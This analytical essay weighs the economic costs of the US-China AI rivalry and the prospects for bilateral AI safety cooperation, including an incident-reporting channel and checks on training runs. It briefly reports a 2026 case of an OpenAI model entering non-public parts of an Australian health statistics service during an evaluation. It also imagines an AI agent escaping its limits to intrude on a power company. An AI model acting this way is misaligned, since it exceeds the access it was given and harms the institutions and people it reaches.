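In Graylin and Triolo's argument, people ultimately lose benefits that AI could have brought, and these may be large. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI meets trade*, estimate that AI will raise annual growth in income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country. After ten years, people would be about 1% richer at the bottom of that range and nearly 10% richer at the top. Countries that adopt little AI would still gain from cheaper imports and from knowledge that spreads across borders.

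The rivalry could shrink these gains by dividing researchers and data, leading countries to build duplicate factories, raising chip prices and producing incompatible standards. It can also move money into military projects and cut poorer countries off from the best systems. Economists have modelled some of these effects in detail but have almost no figures for others.

### What a technological split could cost

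The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published one of the fullest models in 2021, before the current boom in AI. Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021), in *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, asked what would happen if rival powers almost completely stopped trading high-tech goods with each other. Their category is much wider than AI and includes electronics, machinery and vehicles. In the model, barriers rise until at least 95% of this trade disappears, and output then falls for three reasons:

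- Exporters lose customers, buyers pay more for substitutes, and both invest less.
- Workers and capital move into making things that the other country makes more efficiently.
- Companies learn less from research done in the other country.

To estimate the effect on learning, Cerdeiro and colleagues compared productivity across industries with the stock of research spending at home and abroad, giving foreign research more weight where they expected inventors to cite it in patents. Between 2000 and 2013, foreign research added roughly 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the leading technological countries. The researchers assume that the flow of research between the separated countries stops completely for eight years and then recovers over three, but that the lost productivity growth is never made up. If Chinese research had been adding 0.1 points a year to American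 productivity growth, for example, eight years without it would leave American productivity about 0.8% lower.

Much depends on whether other countries have to choose a side. The table shows the long-run change in output when only China and the United States separate, counting just the misplaced workers and capital:

| Country | Others trade with both | Others trade only with their main partner's bloc |
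|---|---|---|
| China | −0.6% | −1.4% |
| United States | −0.4% | −0.7% |
| Germany | 0.0% | −3.3% |
| South Korea | +0.1% | −2.0% |
| Japan | +0.1% | −1.0% |
| Mexico | +0.4% | +0.8% |

Mexico gains because it sells mostly to the United States and faces less Chinese competition there. South Korea's factories depend on both blocs, so having to choose between them hurts it badly. With all three effects included, many economies could lose around 5% of GDP. China usually loses the most, but when only China and the United States separate, the United States loses almost as much as China from the interruption in learning.

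The 5% figure is a poor forecast of what the AI rivalry will cost. Most countries still deal with both powers, a situation closer to the milder column's scenario, and neither government has stopped all high-tech trade. But the model leaves out foreign investment and incompatible standards. Cerdeiro and colleagues warn that diverging standards could make the losses last by making it harder to reconnect later, but they don't estimate the size of this effect.

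Newer models also predict losses. Jinji and Ozawa (2024) find in *Impact of Technological Decoupling between the United States and China on Trade* that decoupling leaves both countries and the world as a whole worse off. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025) find that trade wars cost substantially more once a model also accounts for companies innovating less when their markets shrink and learning less when they trade less.

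Outcomes so far look better than these models suggest. *Playing with Blocs* (Bonadio, Huo and colleagues, 2025) estimated how trade costs changed between each pair of countries from 2015 to 2023, then calculated the effect on incomes. Trade became more expensive between the American and Chinese blocs but cheaper within them. These changes raised real income in the median country by 0.4% to 0.6%, and 51 of the 66 countries in the model gained. But the calculation leaves out the transfer of knowledge, which accounts for much of the American loss in the 2021 model, and it ends before the trade war of 2025.

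Other estimates in this debate are much larger, but they cover the economy in general and don't measure the cost of the AI race. The IMF's *The High Cost of Global Economic Fragmentation* estimated that trade restrictions could cut world output by as much as 7% in the long term. With technological separation added, the loss could reach 12% in some countries, as Jaya reported for the news service RTTNews. The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) estimates that fragmentation already costs the world $213 billion to $307 billion a year.

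### An estimate for AI itself

The IMF has since modelled AI specifically. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, start with a benchmark country's productivity gain from AI and scale it for every other region:

gain = benchmark gain × access × (preparedness × exposure) / (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure)

Exposure is the share of jobs that AI could substantially affect. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access covers chips, data centres, data and similar inputs, and equals 1 when nothing restricts them.

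In services and construction, for example, which make up most of the economy almost everywhere, the United States scores 0.77 for preparedness and 0.67 for exposure, while low-income countries score 0.35 and 0.47. So even with full access, the sector's productivity gain in low-income countries is only about 32% of the American gain.

If AI raises productivity quickly and every region has full access, GDP after ten years is 5.4% higher in the United States than it would otherwise have been. It is 3.5% higher in China, about 3% higher in other emerging economies and 2.7% higher in low-income countries. If AI does less for productivity, all these gains are about a third as large.

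Cerutti and colleagues then simulate halving access to AI for low-income countries and for all emerging economies except China, citing geopolitics and possible export restrictions. These countries' GDP gain falls by about one percentage point, or roughly a third. Emerging economies lose somewhat more than the poorest countries, which had less use for AI to begin with. The gains for rich countries and China barely change.

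Poor countries can fall behind with little effect on world totals. The countries that lose access produce about a fifth of the world's output, so their loss comes to only about 0.2% of world GDP, but most of the world's people live in them. WTO economists find that AI could raise world trade by 34% to 37% by 2040, a narrow range given how much their scenarios differ on whether poorer countries catch up.

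This is the best available estimate supporting the claim that rivalry would deprive people of AI's benefits, but it has two serious limits. Cerutti and colleagues assumed the halving rather than deriving it from an actual export rule. Their 2025 model also gives China full access, so the estimate omits the separation between China and the United States. The 2021 model includes that separation but not AI, so neither model estimates the combined effect.

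*AI in a Fragmenting World* (Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) finds that fragmentation slows the spread of AI by raising trade costs, restricting flows of technology and data, and reducing cross-border investment. But it also finds that countries which keep links with several partners could capture diverted business and do better than they would have without fragmentation. For a country like Singapore, being forced to choose between the US and China may therefore be more dangerous than the rivalry itself.

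### Is rivalry what keeps poorer countries from AI?

The IMF's formula suggests that poor countries have bigger problems than export controls. In the services example, halving access cuts a low-income country's gain from 32% of the American level to 16%. If the country instead kept full access and became as well prepared as the United States, its gain would rise to 70%. *Unlocking the Potential* (2026), an IMF paper on sub-Saharan Africa, lists unreliable electricity, poor digital infrastructure and a shortage of technical skills among the obstacles. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), from the OECD, adds a lack of finance and a smaller share of the knowledge-intensive services that gain most from AI. These problems would remain even if the US-China rivalry ended.

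Still, access to AI models can disappear suddenly. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a US government order that applied only to foreign nationals. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) explain in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the company couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, so it had to withdraw the models for everyone. The order covered even foreign staff at American companies and people defending allied countries' computer networks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington lifted the order on 30 June and that Fable 5 was due back worldwide the next day.

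The government's stated reason was a possible jailbreak, a way round the models' safeguards against hacking, so the episode is weak evidence about rivalry with China. It does show other governments that they can lose access to American AI through a decision they have no say in. Graylin and Rosenwasser think this pushes those governments towards Chinese open-weight models, and they present three foreign releases as responses to the order. One of these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, came out the next day. But a strong model takes much longer than a day to build, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of the release.

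### Dearer chips and duplicate factories

*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that American chip firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year after a complete break with China. Long works for ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants export controls kept to a minimum. Firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan, Japan and mainland China would pick up about $71 billion of those sales. The world as a whole would lose whatever buyers gave up by settling for chips that were not their first choice, plus any research that American firms could no longer afford.

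Federal Reserve researchers found that existing chip controls cut American firms' market value by more than $150 billion, according to Lawfare, which adds that companies do less research when they can sell to fewer customers. But the fall in share prices reflects what investors expected, and AI chip sales outside China have boomed since.

The rivalry harms China more directly. One defender of the export controls told The Cipher Brief that they impose "a large differential cost" on Chinese AI. China is also spending heavily to replace what it can't buy. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards more than 70% self-sufficiency.

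Splitting chip production between two separate industries would make chips more expensive even if both succeed, because manufacturers improve with practice. Suppose the cost of a chip falls by 20% each time total output doubles. Two industries that each make half the world's chips would be one doubling behind a single industry that makes them all, so their chips would cost 25% more. Competition between the two could offset some of this by reducing profit margins. A second industry would also limit the damage from an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan, because there would be advanced plants elsewhere. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of the net cost for AI.

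Military spending is even harder to judge. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, much of it for drones. That is under 2% of what the largest technology companies will spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, which Graylin and Rosenwasser put at roughly $725 billion. China publishes no comparable figure. Spending is also an imperfect measure of what civilians lose, because some military research later finds civilian uses, as satellite navigation did, and the loss of a few hundred gifted engineers to weapons work could matter more than their salaries suggest. At present, there is little support for the claim that the rivalry is depriving civilian AI of money.

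### Do international teams do better research?

If American and Chinese researchers do their best work together, separating them harms everyone. *China and the U.S. Produce more Impactful AI Research when Collaborating Together*, a study cited in *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science* (2024), found that joint papers were cited more than similar papers by researchers from only one of the two countries. A review of AI in the life sciences, *Application of artificial intelligence in life science*, found that papers with more authors and more institutions appeared in more prestigious journals.

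Neither result proves that collaboration improves the science. Successful researchers find foreign partners more easily, and they would probably have written influential papers anyway. Matching similar papers reduces this problem but can't remove it, because databases don't record talent or ambition. Joint papers also have home audiences in both countries. Suppose a paper normally gets ten citations from its authors' own country and five from the other. A joint paper of the same quality might get ten from each, and would look a third more influential.

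A sudden barrier to collaboration provides much stronger evidence of cause and effect. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health began investigating scientists it suspected of hiding foreign ties, mostly with China. The political scientists and economists Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts, Ye Wang and Eddie Yang compared American scientists who had worked with Chinese partners with those who had partners elsewhere. Those with Chinese partners became less productive afterwards, and their citations fell more than their number of papers. But the evidence comes from medicine and biology, and fear of investigation may have done as much harm as the loss of partners.

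China's AI research may depend less on the United States than such results suggest. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that Chinese authors wrote more than 70% of the country's AI papers without foreign partners, and that under 12% had American co-authors. It concludes that learning from abroad played a secondary role in China's growth. But co-authorship misses a lot of learning, such as when a researcher in Beijing reads an American paper and improves on its method.

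The loss from reduced data sharing is even harder to assess. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warned that a government that sees AI as an arms race will be much less willing to share data and software, even for problems that all countries face. A loss is plausible in medicine, where a model trained on one country's patients may work less well on another's, but there is no good estimate of its size.

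### What competition has produced

Rivalry also makes governments and companies spend money they would otherwise have kept, most clearly on chips. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in subsidies for factories, and China's third national chip fund raised about $47.5 billion in 2024. New plants add capacity, but they may also waste money by duplicating plants elsewhere.

It is much less clear that rivalry with China explains private spending. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta mostly compete with each other, and would be building data centres even if China had no AI industry. Graylin and Rosenwasser also doubt that the investment is a benefit. They call it a bet on loss-making laboratories whose gains will spread to everyone, and fear that the American economy will suffer if the bet fails.

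Cheap models are a more convincing benefit. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the price of using some frontier models has fallen by over 99%. Better chips, better software and competition among American firms explain part of the fall, but Chinese companies have added pressure by giving away strong open-weight models, which developers abroad have adopted quickly. Cerutti and colleagues credit China's progress partly to cheaper ways of training models, and think open models could lower barriers for poorer countries. American chip controls probably encouraged these cheaper methods and, if so, have helped to make AI cheaper in countries the controls were never aimed at.

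A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. Just holding them in memory takes 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which few schools or clinics in a poor country could afford. A model with 8 billion parameters needs only about 4 gigabytes and runs on a decent laptop, but it is much less capable. For most users, the practical benefit of a large open-weight model is that many companies can host it and compete on price, so no single company or government can easily switch it off everywhere.

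### The space race as a precedent

People who think rivalry is good for innovation often point to the space race. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, and the United States responded by putting people on the Moon in 1969. NASA, the American space agency, received over 4% of the federal budget at its peak in 1966. The Apollo programme was one of the first large customers for integrated circuits, the ancestors of today's AI chips.

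The space race shows that fear of a rival can release public money on a scale that ordinary politics rarely allows, but not that a race is an unusually good way to spend it. The economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley found that NASA's contracts raised output and employment in the industries that received them, but by about as much as other government spending would have. Political support also faded quickly, and NASA's budget was already falling before the first Moon landing.

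The space race is also a weak comparison because it had an agreed endpoint and few paying customers, while AI has hundreds of millions of users and no clear endpoint. The United States and the Soviet Union also traded so little that they could create new technology without breaking many existing ties, which the United States and China can't do.

### Do developing countries want AI more?

Graylin and Triolo claimed that people in developing countries view AI more favourably than people in rich ones. If they are right, the people who would lose most from restricted access also want the technology most.

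Surveys largely support them. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, reported in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. But Ipsos polls people online, so its samples in poorer countries are more urban, educated and connected than the population.

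In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, attitudes to AI seemed to differ between much of Asia and the West at least as much as between poor and rich countries. About half of adults in both the United States and Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16% in South Korea, a rich country. Just 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half of Americans, so some of the optimism in poorer countries may fade or grow as people get to know the technology.

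### How firm are the losses?

The losses researchers have measured so far are modest. They include a fall in American chipmakers' market value and weaker output among American life scientists who had worked with Chinese partners. Foreign users also lost access to two leading models for under three weeks, though for reasons that had little to do with China. Trade data up to 2023 show no loss of income for the typical country.

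The rivalry could plausibly reduce poorer countries' gains from AI, and a percentage point of GDP after ten years is a reasonable guess if their access does halve. It could also plausibly make chips cost more and lead American and Chinese companies to learn less from each other, but nobody has reliably estimated either effect for AI.

A loss of 5% of GDP in many countries is speculative, because it would take a near-complete split in high-tech trade, far beyond AI. Claims that the rivalry will delay cures for diseases or other major discoveries are also speculative, because no one can count the discoveries that separated researchers failed to make. These claims could still be true, and the harm could exceed all the losses in the economic models.

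## Can the two countries cooperate on AI safety while they compete?

Graylin and Triolo proposed that the United States and China work together to identify and reduce the dangers of AI, above all its use by criminals and extremists. They also wanted the two countries to help write a global framework for regulating the most advanced models, and to stop creating new barriers to the technology. Washington and Beijing have tried a small part of this since 2024, with one long interruption.

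### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. An official from the National Security Council and an envoy from the State Department led the American side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A department of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side.

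The first concrete result came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of unofficial talks, which Brookings itself convened with Tsinghua University in Beijing. The promise required little of either government, since there is no sign that either wanted a machine to make that decision. The Geneva talks lapsed after Trump took office, which the Asia Society attributes mainly to who staffed the talks.

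Trump and Xi agreed to restart intergovernmental talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Trade negotiators took over from diplomats. According to an analysis from Fudan University, this had an advantage because the trade teams already met often, but the talks were likely to lean towards matters such as export controls. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September during a round of trade talks in the United States.

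Days later Xi came to Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both official texts, which differ slightly. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text kept the term "AI" and put the next exchange "in November".

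Whether they met that deadline depends on what counts as an exchange. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Two days later Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, at a meeting that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. There is no clear public evidence that officials held a separate session before the end of the month.

### What the two governments have promised

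The dialogue commits each side to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that it does not commit them to slow development. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary did not list that topic.

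Bessent described the incident channel as a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. But EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after a warning. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

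A recent case shows why the threshold matters. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Under a national-security threshold, Washington would probably have had no reason to tell Beijing. But Chinese officials might reasonably want to know about such an incident, since an American model could break into their government's computers next.

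A warning about an AI accident could make the other country less likely to suspect an attack. Suppose an intrusion into a Chinese power company comes from American servers, and Beijing sees a 30% chance that Washington ordered it and a 70% chance that an AI agent escaped its limits. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning 90% of the time after an accident, and a false warning 30% of the time after a deliberate attack. A warning would then lower Beijing's estimate of a deliberate attack from 30% to 12.5%. If Washington were equally likely to send a warning in both cases, the estimate would stay at 30%.

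The Washington Times (2020) reported that some American officials feared this kind of deception, and that new crisis channels with China could be used for attacks.

With the same figures, Beijing's estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack would rise to 75% if no warning came. A channel could therefore make a crisis worse if Washington stayed silent only because an AI company hadn't yet told it about the accident. Each government needs its own companies to report incidents quickly for the channel to work, which is a matter for domestic law.

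### Did they agree on "minimum guardrails"?

After the Shenzhen summit of 19 November, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and the official accounts support only a narrower claim.

China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides would draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase they had used in May. The ministry gave no details or timetable, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

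The following day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

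If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but it is also easier to evade. Suppose an AI system picks 500 targets and an officer has an hour to approve them. A human would then approve every target, but with only about seven seconds to judge each one. A useful agreement would have to specify how much time and information the human must have. Until the governments publish a text, "minimum guardrails" is best read as a loose description of a verbal understanding about military AI.

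### Two views of global rules

Trump will talk to China about AI but rejects international rules for it. According to Stan, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan adds that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

Xi said at the Washington summit that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside its dialogue with the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In November, after the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, the ministry objected to exclusive groups in AI (Jiemian, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理*, 2026).

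The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Zhao, an analyst interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), says China tends to use private, bilateral channels for serious exchanges and multilateral forums for publicity. Beijing also risks little by calling for UN rules while it expects Washington to refuse them. Xi's words are therefore weak evidence that China would accept binding limits on its own laboratories. Trump's refusal doesn't rule out a bilateral deal.

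### What made the 1963 hotline useful

Reporters have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The original was a teletype machine that sent typed messages between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis, before the link existed, the Soviet embassy in Washington had to hand its messages to a runner and hope that he went straight to the telegraph office (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

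The United States proposed the hotline in December 1962, and the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963. The two countries signed a memorandum that June and opened the line on 30 August, according to Steven Miller's history for the Stanley Center (2020). Most other arms control had stalled at the time, and Miller calls the hotline the first exception. Neither side had to give up a weapon or let in an inspector, so they could agree on it without trusting each other.

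The AI channel is not yet late by that standard. The hotline took nearly five months from Soviet acceptance to first use, and five months from the Washington summit would be late February 2027. But the Soviet and American governments had an easier job in one respect, because both already knew what a nuclear emergency looked like. They still needed a second agreement, in 1971, requiring them to report nuclear accidents and give notice of some missile launches. The AI channel needs that kind of detail from the start, since an "AI incident" could mean anything from a faulty chatbot to an attack on a power grid.

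American and Soviet leaders used their hotline during the Cold War, including during the 1967 Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to Ruhl. The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a military one since 2008, but Beijing rarely uses such links in a crisis, according to War on the Rocks. Chinese officials did not answer an American call during the spy balloon incident of 2023. In 2020, however, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared an attack, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the military line to reassure his counterpart.

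Nobody knows how much hotlines reduce the risk of war, because governments keep most crisis messages secret and nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline. *Call me maybe*, a report from the charity adviser Founders Pledge, stresses this uncertainty and adds that existing links might fail in a nuclear war or a major cyberattack. The case for an AI channel is that it costs very little and could prevent a disaster.

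One way to overcome China's reluctance is to use the channel when nothing is wrong. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published in the newsletter logogram, recommends regular technical exchanges to keep the channel working. It also proposes making the channel voluntary, limiting it to technical facts about incidents, and designing it so that neither side gains an advantage. Officials who speak regularly would find it easier to call each other in an emergency, and each side would learn how honest the other usually is.

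### Which kinds of cooperation need trust?

Putting Graylin and Triolo's programme into practice would take several separate measures. Some are already under way, some need little trust, and others would expose a country badly if its rival cheated:

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI risks | Tried in 2024, revived in 2026 | Very little |
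| Warnings about AI accidents | Agreed in September, details undefined | Little |
| Shared methods for testing models | On the American agenda for the dialogue | Little, if each side keeps its sensitive results |
| Warnings about criminals and terrorists | Feasible, with no announced programme | Little |
| Human control of nuclear and major military decisions | Affirmed in 2024 for nuclear weapons, wider in Bessent's account | Little to promise, a great deal to rely on |
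| Common limits on frontier models | No agreement, and Washington rejects global rules | A great deal |
| Fewer chip controls | Washington tightened them in November | A great deal |

Governments often share warnings out of self-interest. If Chinese officials learned that a terrorist group was using an American model to design a pathogen, they would want Washington to stop it, because an epidemic could reach China too. Washington could check the tip for itself before acting. The main drawback for Beijing would be revealing how it found out.

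Limits on frontier models are much harder because a country that obeys them could fall behind if the other secretly ignores them. Easing chip controls raises a similar problem, since Washington can't take back chips it has sold and would have to trust China not to use them for weapons or to rush toward superintelligence. Of Graylin and Triolo's proposals, fewer barriers is therefore the one American officials are least likely to accept first, though more exchanges in safer areas might eventually make it easier to accept.

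### What could each side check?

Verification doesn't have to be perfect to make a deal worthwhile. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 3 points a month to each country, and secret cheating is worth 5 a month until the other side finds out, after which both race openly and get 1 a month. Over two years, an honest country gets 72. A country that cheats from the start and is caught after *k* months gets 5*k* + (24 − *k*), or 24 + 4*k*. This exceeds 72 only if *k* is more than 12, so inspectors have a year to detect the cheating. But if cheating could bring a decisive strategic advantage within six months, discovering it after a year would be too late.

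Large numbers of chips are the easiest thing to check, because satellites and electricity records can reveal many of the data centres that house them. Inspectors could then count the chips and compare the total with factory and sales records. But smuggled chips would leave serious gaps in those records. For a full count, inspectors would also need the records of Chinese chip plants, which Beijing has little reason to share.

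A rough calculation suggests that a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold in the American investment ban, would be hard to hide. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in a format that developers often use for training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the run would need about 32,000 chips for three months. They would draw nearly 50 megawatts, enough to attract attention.

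A training run the size of DeepSeek's V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, would need only about 1,100 chips and 1.6 megawatts, so it could easily pass for ordinary data centre work. A developer could also split a larger run between several sites. As training methods improve, developers can do more with the same amount of compute, so a fixed limit on compute becomes less useful each year.

Ruhl suggests that an agreement on AI incidents could require each country to notify the other of major training runs. Inspectors with access to a data centre might check these notices by measuring the traffic between chips, because conventional training makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while chips answering users' questions mostly work in smaller groups. Newer training methods make the two uses harder to tell apart, since a model may spend much of its training generating answers and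 learning from the results.

Other promises would be close to impossible to verify from outside. Inspectors can't learn from counting chips how capable a model is, whether its developer reported its tests honestly, or whether someone has kept a secret copy. An army could show inspectors a weapon that requires human approval, then change its software after they leave. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI therefore depends on each side recognising for itself that machines might start a war nobody wants.

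Testing the models themselves is possible but currently favours the United States. American government testers can examine the leading Chinese models because their weights are public, but Chinese testers can't do the same with the best American models. If the dialogue leads to shared testing, Beijing may ask for access to the American models, and the companies that own them will have strong reasons to refuse.

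### Secrets, delay and changes of government

Some Americans fear that safety talks would give away secrets, and on certain subjects they could. A detailed test of whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons contains clues about how to make them, and a method for keeping an AI agent under control might also make it more useful to an army. But governments can discuss how to run a test without handing over the questions, the results or the model. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he thinks distrust could delay even this.

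Others suspect that Beijing only wants to buy time. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, told Reuters that China's goal in the 2026 summits was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said in the same AsiaOne report that China would now keep its promises "step by step" instead of all at once. That could be a stalling tactic or a sensible way to deal with a partner who might break the deal.

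Delay helps China only if the talks lead the United States to hold something back. The dialogue does not require a slowdown, and the American rule against renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The greater risk is letting trade negotiators run the safety talks. They may trade a safety measure for a tariff cut, or let the incident channel lapse if the trade truce collapses. An emergency channel ought to keep working when other cooperation has broken down, so it would be safer under a separate agreement.

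Before the Washington summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators had the opposite suspicion, that the United States wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If each government sees the other's interest in safety as a trick, it makes sense to start with measures that would help both even if the suspicion were correct, such as a prompt warning about an escaped AI agent.

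Beijing also has good reason to wonder whether American policy will last. The Geneva talks did not survive a change of president, and in Shenzhen Trump tied good relations to himself and Xi. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that he told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The 1963 hotline survived many changes of leader because it had a signed agreement, dedicated equipment and staff to keep it running. The AI channel could last too if the governments gave it the same things before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

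### Britain's Manchester Compact

A third country might help the United States and China agree to something that neither wants to concede to the other. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

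Cooperation has a precedent in the declaration that the United States and China both signed at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The declaration committed its signatories to little, and the Manchester Compact would require more. Trump and Xi have each accepted human control in some form, and they have agreed in principle to tell each other about incidents. Independent checks would be the hardest part, because they would let outsiders examine American laboratories, and Washington has already asked the G20 to stay out of governing AI.

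Britain isn't neutral either. It was a founding signatory of the American-led Pax Silica, and its AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together with the US government. Beijing may therefore trust British inspectors no more than American ones. The institute's experience would still be useful for the more modest task of writing a common definition of a serious AI incident. The United States and China could adopt such a definition for their own channel without agreeing to any inspections.
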